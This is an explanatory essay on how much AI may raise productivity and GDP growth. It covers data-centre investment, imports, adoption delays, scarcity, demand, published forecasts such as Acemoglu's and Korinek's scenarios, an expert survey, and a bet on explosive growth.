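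If AI were the main cause, productivity should also have sped up most in the industries that can use it most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compare industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but growth has been fairly steady in every group. Soto and colleagues point out that experiments usually measure single tasks. A programmer who writes code 10 percent faster doesn't make the firm 10 percent more productive if the code then waits for review.

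Furman thinks AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Productivity rose roughly 14 percent over that time, so AI would account for about one thirtieth of the increase. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that the gains of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity at all.

Bank of America estimates AI's current effect at 0.1 percent a year. In Lichtenberg's account of the reasoning, AI can transform about 20 percent of workplace tasks, but only 23 percent of those are worth automating at today's prices. Automating a task saves about 27 percent of its labour cost, and labour is about half of all costs. Multiplying these numbers gives a gain of roughly 0.6 percent even if every firm adopted AI immediately. The bank expects a much larger gain as AI becomes cheaper and more capable, so its low estimate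 is not a limit on future gains.

Analysts at the research firm Gavekal think AI is already raising productivity. In Exame's *Crescimento artificial* (2026), they note that productivity has risen in 13 of the last 14 quarters, with much of the gain in services, where AI should matter most. They argue that GDP growth has stayed ordinary because the workforce is shrinking. They may be right about GDP, but that doesn't show that AI caused the gains in services.

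Some benefits may also go unmeasured. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* points out that free services add almost nothing to measured output, although the hours spent building them still count as labor. Good advice from a free chatbot makes someone better off without raising GDP.

### How much do data centres add?

Building data centres can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. But GDP includes only domestic production, so it rises by less than companies spend when they import equipment. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is for chips and other computer equipment, much of which comes from Asia. ColoradoBiz illustrates the effect of imports with an American store that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which raises US GDP by roughly the $500 difference.

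Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, shows that estimates of technology investment's contribution to growth depend on the method. Investment in data centres and in computers, software and other information-processing equipment accounted for 50 percent of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. A narrower definition of technology lowers this to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36 percent. Knightley's estimate for AI alone is about a third.

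Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that, in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

| Period | Estimate by | Contribution to US growth after imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Goldman Sachs | none |
| 2025 | Morningstar | 0.4 percentage points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points |
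| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | about none |

Morningstar says Goldman's estimate leaves out data-centre buildings, equipment other than computers, and AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. The first-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), which also reports that net computer imports alone took 0.45 points off growth. The third-quarter figure also leaves out buildings. According to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), imports were unusually high that quarter, partly because companies bought some equipment ahead of new tariffs.

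None of these estimates shows whether AI makes workers more productive. A data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. Investment adds directly to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same huge amount every year, the direct contribution would fall to zero.

### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

Most people already have a phone or computer, so AI companies don't have to run a new wire to every customer, as electric companies did. By August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, 55 percent of Americans and 37 percent of workers used generative AI, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). Electric light had reached a far smaller share of homes after two decades.

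But using a tool is only the first step. An office that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is a little like a factory that replaced its steam engine with electric power but kept the belts that drove its machines. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

AI could also shorten the later steps. Unlike electric motors, AI systems can help with their own adoption by writing the software that connects them to a company's records, drafting new procedures and teaching staff to use them. Entrepreneurs can start new firms around AI instead of waiting for old ones to change, though these firms would still have to win customers, get licences and, in many industries, put up buildings.

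Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Redesigning a company is an open-ended task, so AI may help less with its own deployment than one would expect from its test scores.

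Speeding up one step can also leave the next one as slow as before. The Gradient gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI writes the summaries, people still have to do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper. A laboratory that gets ideas faster than it can test them may choose better experiments, but it still gets results only as fast as it can run them.

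### What can delay explain?

Because firms take time to adapt to new technology, AI could improve rapidly while productivity statistics remain ordinary. Those statistics are therefore weak evidence about how fast the economy will grow once firms have adapted. But they would look much the same if AI's benefits were modest. Soto and colleagues recommend watching for a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, which would help distinguish delayed benefits from modest ones.

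Slow adoption spreads a gain over more years. The table shows how much growth AI would add each year, on average, if it eventually doubled output or raised it tenfold.

| Time until all firms have adapted | AI eventually doubles output | AI eventually raises output tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% a year | 8% a year |
| 10 years | 7.2% a year | 26% a year |
| 3 years | 26% a year | 115% a year |

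Electric motors took about thirty years to go from 5 to 82 percent of factory power. If firms adapted to AI at that pace, even a tenfold gain from it wouldn't bring explosive growth. If they adapted in three years, the same gain would push growth well above 30 percent a year. How fast firms adapt therefore matters about as much as how useful AI becomes.

Some delays never end. Nuclear power has supplied a roughly constant share of the world's energy since the 1990s, though people in the 1950s hoped it would make electricity almost free. But if AI could make an economy grow by 30 percent a year, every large country would have to restrict it to hold that growth back permanently. A country that allowed it would double its output in less than three years, which would put great pressure on its rivals to follow.

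A delay that recurs with every improvement can limit fast growth, whereas a single delay only postpones it. If firms needed a year to retrain staff and reorganise around each new generation of machines, they couldn't make good use of a new generation every two weeks. Most of that year would go into teaching people and getting them to agree. If machines ran the whole company, engineers could send a new procedure to every machine at once, though the company would still have to wait for permits and new buildings.

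## Would advanced automation end scarcity?

If firms adopted AI quickly and machines could do nearly every job, many things would become very cheap. Technologists often call this abundance. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $400 after twenty years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas note that Elon Musk endorsed this advice.

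Economists call a good scarce if people would take more of it than exists when it is free, so that having more of it means giving up something else. Bread is scarce in this sense even in a well-stocked supermarket, but ordinary air is not. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas argues that advanced AI would change which things are scarce without ending scarcity. The growth rate of measured output would then depend partly on how much people want things that machines can't make more of.

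### Keynes's forecast

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the economist John Maynard Keynes, contains the best-known forecast of an end to scarcity. Keynes wrote it during the Depression, when many people expected living standards to stagnate or fall. He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, provided there were no major wars and no large rise in population. He concluded that the economic problem is not "the permanent problem of the human race" (reproduced on the blog *Reading Room*). He expected people to still want a little work, so they might share what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

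Keynes was right about income, even though there was a world war and a very large rise in population. At the American trend of 2 percent a year, income per person grows about sevenfold in a century, and British income has risen roughly fivefold since 1930.

He was wrong about hours. A full-time job in the United States still takes about 40 hours a week. Even in Germany, where hours are among the shortest in the rich world, workers average about 26 hours a week over the year. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This may explain why people whose pay barely rose didn't cut their hours, but not why so many highly paid lawyers and managers work more than 40 hours a week.

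American incomes are seven times as high as in 1930, so someone on average pay could in principle earn that year's average income in about six hours a week. Hardly anyone works so little, partly because people now want antibiotics, air conditioning and foreign holidays, and partly because few employers offer such a job. Keynes anticipated some of this. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to be superior to others, which he thought might be insatiable. But he expected people to satisfy the first kind of need fairly soon and then turn to other things, and he underestimated how many new goods they would come to regard as necessities.

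### What machines can't make more of

Altman's $400 house would still need a plot of land, and in expensive cities the land often costs more than the building. Robots could build any number of flats, but they couldn't add more land beside Central Park. If incomes rose tenfold and people kept spending the same share on such sites, the price of each site would rise tenfold while the number of sites stayed the same. Altman's essay allows for this by proposing a yearly tax on land.

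The supply of useful land is less fixed than it seems, because people mostly want land for the benefits of its location. Cars turned distant farmland into suburbs, and cheap construction would make it easier to build upwards where planners allow it. Minerals are a weaker example of scarcity, since Binder doesn't expect most metals to run out early.

Status is scarce by definition, since only one person in a hundred can be in the richest 1 percent. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that buyers offered about twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of people would not be able to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In a later study with Graelin Mandel, people bidding for art prints paid 44 percent more for a human-made print if it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for an only copy if AI had helped to make the print.

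These experiments show that people will pay for exclusivity, but not what share of a much larger income they would spend on it. They also don't show that status goods need human labour, because even the AI-made print gained value from being unique. A carmaker with no human workers could still sell a limited edition. Where supply really is fixed, as with old paintings, richer bidders only raise the price, which adds nothing to real output.

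### Work that people want people to do

Imas expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a service is part of its value. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, hotel staff and live performers. His opening example is Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making and then decided this had been a mistake. Its chief executive said that ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes persuaded customers to stay, and the company is hiring more baristas per store. This is weak evidence for a wider shift because it comes from a single coffee chain, and one of the changes, better seats, doesn't require staff.

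In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Economies have changed in a similar way as they have grown. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because people can eat only so much. Diego Comin and colleagues estimate that rising incomes account for more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. The Baumol effect, which makes human services relatively expensive, would therefore add to a shift toward services that rising incomes would cause anyway.

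Trammell disagrees in a comment on Imas's essay. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent more on human performers than the poor have, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet the share of spending on human performers is close to zero. Trammell thinks this is mostly because people invented other things to spend money on. He argues that predicting future spending from how billionaires spend today is like predicting the budget of an American on $40,000 from that of a rich man in medieval England.

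Good machine substitutes can also change what people want. Before recording, anyone who wanted to hear music needed a musician present. Most listening now involves no live performer, and few people mind. Imas replies that factory goods replaced craftsmen's work when most households were too poor to care who made their chairs, and that richer people may care more. Chess fits his view, since people still watch human champions long after computers surpassed them.

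For the next decade or two, Imas has the better case, because parents and patients won't quickly get used to machines in place of teachers and nurses. Over several generations, Trammell's historical argument is hard to dismiss. Imas claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that workers' share of income will hold up.

### How a good can become almost free without raising GDP much

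Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year on professional advice (ten hours at $100 an hour) and $9,000 on rent and personal care. AI then cuts the price of advice by three quarters every year. Each time, the household buys twice as many hours, so it spends half as much on advice. The amount of housing and care never changes.

| Year | Price of an hour of advice | Hours bought | Spending on advice | Growth of real GDP |
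|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 10 | $1,000 | – |
| 1 | $25 | 20 | $500 | 6.3% |
| 2 | $6.25 | 40 | $250 | 3.3% |
| 3 | $1.56 | 80 | $125 | 1.7% |
| 4 | $0.39 | 160 | $62.50 | 0.9% |
| 5 | $0.10 | 320 | $31.25 | 0.4% |

The last column uses the American method. Statisticians value both years' quantities at the old prices, then at the new prices, and average the two growth rates. In year 1, output rises from $10,000 to $11,000 at the old prices, or 10 percent, and from $9,250 to $9,500 at the new prices, or 2.7 percent. The average is 6.3 percent, based on the geometric mean of the two growth ratios (the square root of 1.10 times 1.027).

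After five years, advice is a thousand times cheaper and the household uses 32 times as much of it. An economy of such households has grown by 13 percent, or 2.5 percent a year. Statisticians would have found that output quadrupled if they had used year 0 prices throughout, but grew by only 0.3 percent over the five years if they had used year 5 prices. When relative prices change this much, no single figure for growth is fully satisfactory.

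Coyle gives the real example of lighting in a post for the Bennett School of Public Policy. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the working time needed to buy an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent. AI may already be following the same course. The newsletter Import AI describes a paper that finds the US "AI economy" is growing by 2,000 percent a year, though this is hard to see in GDP. An industry that starts at 0.05 percent of the economy and grows 21-fold in a year adds one percentage point to GDP growth measured at the old prices, and less if its prices fall.

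People's welfare may rise by more than GDP. In the example, statisticians could track the price of advice throughout its fall. Suppose instead that the household replaces its lawyer with a free chatbot, which statisticians treat as a different product. Spending on advice falls to zero, so if nothing else changes, measured output falls by 10 percent, even though the household can now have all the advice it wants. *The Jagged Boom* predicts that GDP will also leave out much of the time saved and pain avoided.

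But GDP can also rise faster than welfare. If AI replaced many low-paid workers and a few owners received the gains, total output could grow while millions of people became worse off.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that forecasts of growth above 10 percent in the next ten to fifteen years rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
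- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

They doubt that this will happen and have bet money on slower growth. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, there would be a 17 percent chance that all of them hold. But they aren't independent, since machines that could quickly take over most jobs could probably do research too. The fifth assumption also seems stronger than necessary, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap AI workers can bring growth of 30 percent a year without any new technology.

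In the assumption about spending, Moll and Imas include scarce materials and "messy jobs" as well as human services. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* uses the term "messy jobs" in arguing that AI could do a job's tasks without eliminating the job. According to a summary of a talk at Princeton, such jobs survive because the thinking is bundled with social and physical work.

*From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion piece by an Oxford researcher in The Korea Times, estimates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total American and British output would rise by only 20 percent, because those sectors make up about 20 percent of each economy. Spread over ten years, that gain would still add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the American rate. The piece also assumes that AI will do little for construction, which is doubtful if capable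 robots arrive.

Output can grow at double-digit rates while people still spend much of their money on goods that aren't automated. Suppose people start out spending 60 percent of their money on automated goods, whose quantity grows by 30 percent a year, while the quantity of everything else grows by 2 percent. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, so people spend a smaller share on automated goods as they get cheaper. Output grows by 17 percent in the first year, but growth drops below 10 percent in the sixth and is about 5 percent in the tenth. By then output is 2.7 times its starting level, and growth has averaged just over 10 percent a year.

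The shift in spending slows growth gradually, so a short boom could still bring double-digit growth. The starting point is hard to reach, because machines would have to supply most of what people buy and increase that supply by 30 percent every year. New products could also keep spending on automated goods high for longer. Trammell's reply to Imas is, in effect, a reason to think the elasticity is higher in the long run than it looks today.

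### Who would buy the output?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examines the third assumption with a story about an island. It has 100 workers and 10 owners, who all live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers pick coconuts instead, and output rises. Then machines take over the coconut picking too, and the workers earn nothing. The owners each want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so together they use 200 of the 10,000 units the machines could produce.

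Imas turns this into a model in which firms produce only what people buy:

Y = B / (1 − m)

Y is output, B is the amount people spend regardless of income, and m is the share of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If 60 percent of income goes to workers, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With B at 38, Y is B / (1 − m) = 38 / 0.38 = 100.

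Now AI cuts workers' share to 5 percent, so m falls to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so B rises only to 40. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before. For output to stay at 100, B would have to double.

The simple version leaves out investment. If owners put their savings into new machines, that spending would also support output. Imas estimates that investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a fall, and calls this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. But a scenario of explosive growth already includes such projects, for example robots that pay for themselves in months. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, people reinvest everything.

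Investors would still need to believe that someone would eventually want the final products. A commenter on *AI industrial takeoff* grants that a ruler could fill the solar system with ever larger statues, but doubts that people who predict a doubling every month mean this. The commenter also asks whether ordinary customers could afford the products if robots lowered their wages while AI companies bid up the price of energy and materials.

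Imas discusses a slower way output could fall, taken from "Robots Are Us," a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In it, software becomes more durable, so firms need fewer new programmers. Wages fall and young people save less, which leaves less money for equipment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it is of little use for predicting the 2030s.

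Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because automation is likely to be gradual, new products would attract spending, and governments would respond before output had fallen by half. He favors a national fund that owns shares in companies and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does. People couldn't sell their stakes, so nobody could lose this income through a bad decision or fraud.

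A large relational sector would also give workers money to spend, but it makes the second assumption harder to satisfy. Output grows slowly when people spend most of their income on one another's services. It can grow quickly if they buy machine-made goods instead, but then few people earn wages to buy them. Lasting double-digit growth would probably need both heavy spending on automated goods and some way for people without jobs to share in the profits.

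### What would the extra output be for?

Coyle complains that economists study how much AI could raise productivity but rarely ask what the gains would be for. Scribes in fifteenth-century Europe copied perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, and fifty years after Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books. A scribe might have expected printing to become the main source of growth. Printing changed religion, science and politics, but once people had cheap books, growth depended on solving other problems. Coyle expects the next source of value to be human relationships and trust.

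Coyle accepts that an industry can contribute far more to the economy than its share of GDP suggests. Britain spends only 2 percent of its GDP on generating electricity but couldn't produce most of the rest without it. Many problems also remain unsolved. World output per person is only a little over $20,000 a year at American prices, so most people could use far more than they have, if some of the new income reached them.

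Output could also grow if land stayed scarce. Suppose that land earns 10 percent of income, its supply is fixed, and every other input becomes unlimited. Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links then gives the maximum output. If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is 0.3, output could rise to 2.7 times its present level. With an elasticity of 0.5 it could rise tenfold, and with an elasticity of one there would be no limit.

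A tenfold limit would hardly matter to a forecast of 10 percent annual growth for the next decade, but an economy that doubled every two weeks would reach it in less than seven weeks. Within twenty weeks, or ten doublings, people would have to find uses for an average income of more than $20 million a year.

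## What growth do economists and AI developers expect?

Most economists who have published estimates expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Several leading AI developers expect growth of 10 percent a year or more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists fourteen estimates made since 2023, with effects ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year.

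These numbers measure different things, though people often compare them as if they didn't. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts 0.71 percent from Daron Acemoglu of MIT with 18 percent from Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and calls this a 25-fold difference. But Acemoglu's figure is the total gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years, while Korinek's is GDP growth in a single year. Acemoglu's estimate averages 0.07 percentage points a year, about 250 times smaller than Korinek's. Korinek's figure also comes from a scenario in which machines can do all work within twenty years, which Acemoglu doesn't assume.

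A rise in TFP normally leads to a larger rise in output per hour, because better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more equipment. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply the rise in TFP by about 1.5 to get the rise in output per hour, so Acemoglu's 0.07 points become roughly 0.1.

The table below lists the measures separately. The estimates for TFP and output per hour are from Cunningham's list, and the developers' predictions are from Moll and Imas. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports the projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Federal Reserve. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* describes an estimate by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who also outlined a scenario in which humans go extinct and GDP falls to zero. The table also includes a survey by Karger and colleagues and three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for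 Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Region | Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US | TFP | ten years | AI adds 0.07 points |
| OECD | 2024 | US | TFP | ten years | AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | no single country | TFP | ten years | AI adds 0.68 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | US | output per hour | ten years after wide adoption | AI adds 1.5 points |
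| Dallas Fed economists | 2025 | US | GDP per person | ten years | 2.1% in total |
| CBO and Federal Reserve | 2025–26 | US | GDP | next decade | under 2% in total |
| White House budget office | 2025 | US | GDP | 2025–29 | 2.8% in total |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | US | GDP | 2045–49 | 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI advances rapidly |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | US | GDP | year to the start of 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
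| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026 | not stated | GDP | not stated | 10 to 15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 2024 | not stated | GDP | the decade ahead | 30% or more |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic, endorsed by Elon Musk | 2026 | not stated | output | the 2030s | "economic doublings" |

The developers' predictions are loosely worded. Amodei said AI could push growth to "something like" 10 to 15 percent, and Aschenbrenner wrote that growth "could" reach 30 percent during the decade. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean that the economy will double every year. But the economy would double twice in the 2030s if it grew only 15 percent a year, and three times if it grew 23 percent a year.

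Even the fastest growth in these predictions is far slower than a doubling in weeks. An economy that doubled every year would take 26 years to grow as much as one that doubled every two weeks would grow in a single year.

### How Acemoglu arrived at 0.71 percent

Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, published the estimate that April in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a rule known as Hulten's theorem:

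rise in TFP = share of costs affected × saving on those costs

If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1 percent fewer resources. Acemoglu's inputs, most of which Cunningham lists, are as follows:

- AI could help with about 20 percent of work tasks in the United States.
- Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those, or 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all tasks.
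- AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each task. Labour is about 57 percent of the total cost, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4 percent.
- TFP would therefore rise by 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.71 percent.

Bank of America's estimate of AI's current effect uses nearly the same inputs. Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent, because the early experiments studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as transcribing a recording, where anyone can check the output. Diagnosing a cough is harder for AI to learn, because much depends on the patient and it may take a long time to find out whether the diagnosis was right.

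Several later estimates keep the method but change the inputs. Aghion and Bunel read the evidence on each input differently and get a gain almost ten times as large. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, keeps the 23 percent but assumes that AI could affect 40 percent of GDP and that savings on labour costs will grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. It finds a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. The OECD assumes a saving of 30 percent and includes the benefit to other industries when, for example, legal advice gets cheaper. It then lowers its estimate to account for the Baumol effect.

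The 23 percent is probably the most outdated input. It comes from a study of when it would save money to use computer vision instead of workers for visual tasks. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do at the time. Acemoglu's result is best read as an estimate for the AI of 2023 and modest improvements on it.

Forecast growth stays well below explosive rates even if AI is used much more widely. If firms used AI for every task it could help with, TFP would rise by 3.1 percent instead of 0.71 percent. If AI took over every task in the economy with the same cost saving per task, TFP would rise by 15.4 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year for ten years. Double-digit annual growth would require AI to make tasks far cheaper or to have an effect the formula leaves out.

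Acemoglu's formula counts savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products, such as a cure for a disease that nobody can treat today. Tyler Cowen objects in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes AI won't do anything new. The formula is also accurate only for small changes, and it doesn't model an economy in which machines build more machines.

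Acemoglu remains sceptical. He told Fortune (2026) in August that there was little evidence of wide AI adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed in recent years. He said AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting".

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the best evidence on what a larger group of economists expects. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and experts received $100 an hour.

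The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it now:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
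- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It completes years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The AI experts were hardly more confident, giving the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, compared with the economists' 61. The table shows the median forecasts of annual US growth:

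| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario fall between the overall forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. The economists' overall forecast for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. Most of those nine are close to 2 percent.

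The economists' 3.5 percent is surprisingly low for growth at least fifteen years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. The last decade in which the United States grew faster than that was 1992 to 2001. In that scenario, the economy in 2050 would be only 25 percent larger than in the economists' overall forecast. In their written explanations, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues mention slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some doubt that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

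A gain of 25 percent is close to the 19 percent that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for unlimited cognitive work. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can work in any factory, so much of the physical work that limits growth in that calculation would no longer need people. For their forecast to make sense, the survey's economists would need to expect either very slow adoption or bottlenecks that robots can't relieve. They may also have given the scenario less thought than the ordinary future because they considered it unlikely.

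They were also much less certain about it. The median economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress is 1 to 7 percent a year, so the typical economist still sees about a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent.

Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between those who accepted and those who didn't. The survey also closed before most of the progress of 2026, which might have raised the probability economists give the rapid scenario without changing the growth they expect in it.

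### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute published its scenarios in September 2026. Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios are useful because they show what would have to happen for growth to reach 15 percent by 2030.

Their model starts much like Acemoglu's. The gain in TFP is roughly the product of four factors: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those for which people use it, the gain on each task, and labour's share of income. In the extreme scenario, that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 14 percent, close to the model's exact result of 13.4 percent.

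| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | about 2034 | start of 2030 | start of 2030 | start of 2030 |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4.6% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity on those tasks | 37% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Rise in TFP because of AI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
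| Unemployment | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The gain in the modest scenario is almost the same as in Acemoglu's estimate but arrives several years sooner. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for over seven times as many tasks, and it helps more with each one. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest, and by 2030 they have 56 percent more capital than without AI.

The 15.4 percent is a logarithmic change, which equals 16.6 percent growth in ordinary terms.

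AI would have to spread extremely fast to produce such growth. The model starts from an estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of tasks in mid-2026, a tenth of the 14 percent it could affect. AI's share of tasks would have to double every nine or ten months to reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, whereas electric motors took decades to spread through American factories.

Growth of this kind would also run out. If people used AI for all cognitive work, with the same gain on each task as in 2030, the rough formula gives a total TFP gain of 30 percent, about twice the gain already achieved. Reaching that total would take about two more years at the extreme scenario's pace. Further growth would then depend on better AI or on robots, which the model leaves out.

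Faster research contributes very little to growth. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because researchers still have to do physical experiments. Korinek and colleagues consider this a low estimate because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Still, the result implies that growth could reach 15 percent without an explosion in technology if AI spreads fast enough.

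How easily firms can add capital matters more. If investment responds less to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is only 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent. Korinek and colleagues assumed that investment responds more strongly than historical saving rates imply, arguing that companies can finance data centres worldwide and build them in a year or two. The model leaves out the fall in spending that mass unemployment might cause.

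Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, asking what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran each complete set of answers through the model, and the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer for 2025–29 was 2.4 percent. The surveys used different samples and dates, but much of the gap probably arises because people don't work out what their views on AI imply for GDP. Economists may have the same difficulty with the rapid scenario.

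### What people will bet on

Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho will lose $240,000 if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will lose $60,000. The bet compares output with its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count.

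The believers win four dollars for every dollar they risk, so they break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and their opponents think it is higher. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) favors Moll's side of the bet. Moll would also win if growth were 12 percent, although that would contradict Moll's forecast with Imas that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely. In Korinek's extreme scenario, the believers would win by early 2030.

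Bets like this may understate how confident the believers are. If they win, they will probably be much richer anyway, so the winnings will matter less to them. Someone who expected a dollar to be worth half as much in that case would need a one-in-three chance of winning to break even, rather than one in five. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because Moll would pay the winnings to a charity.

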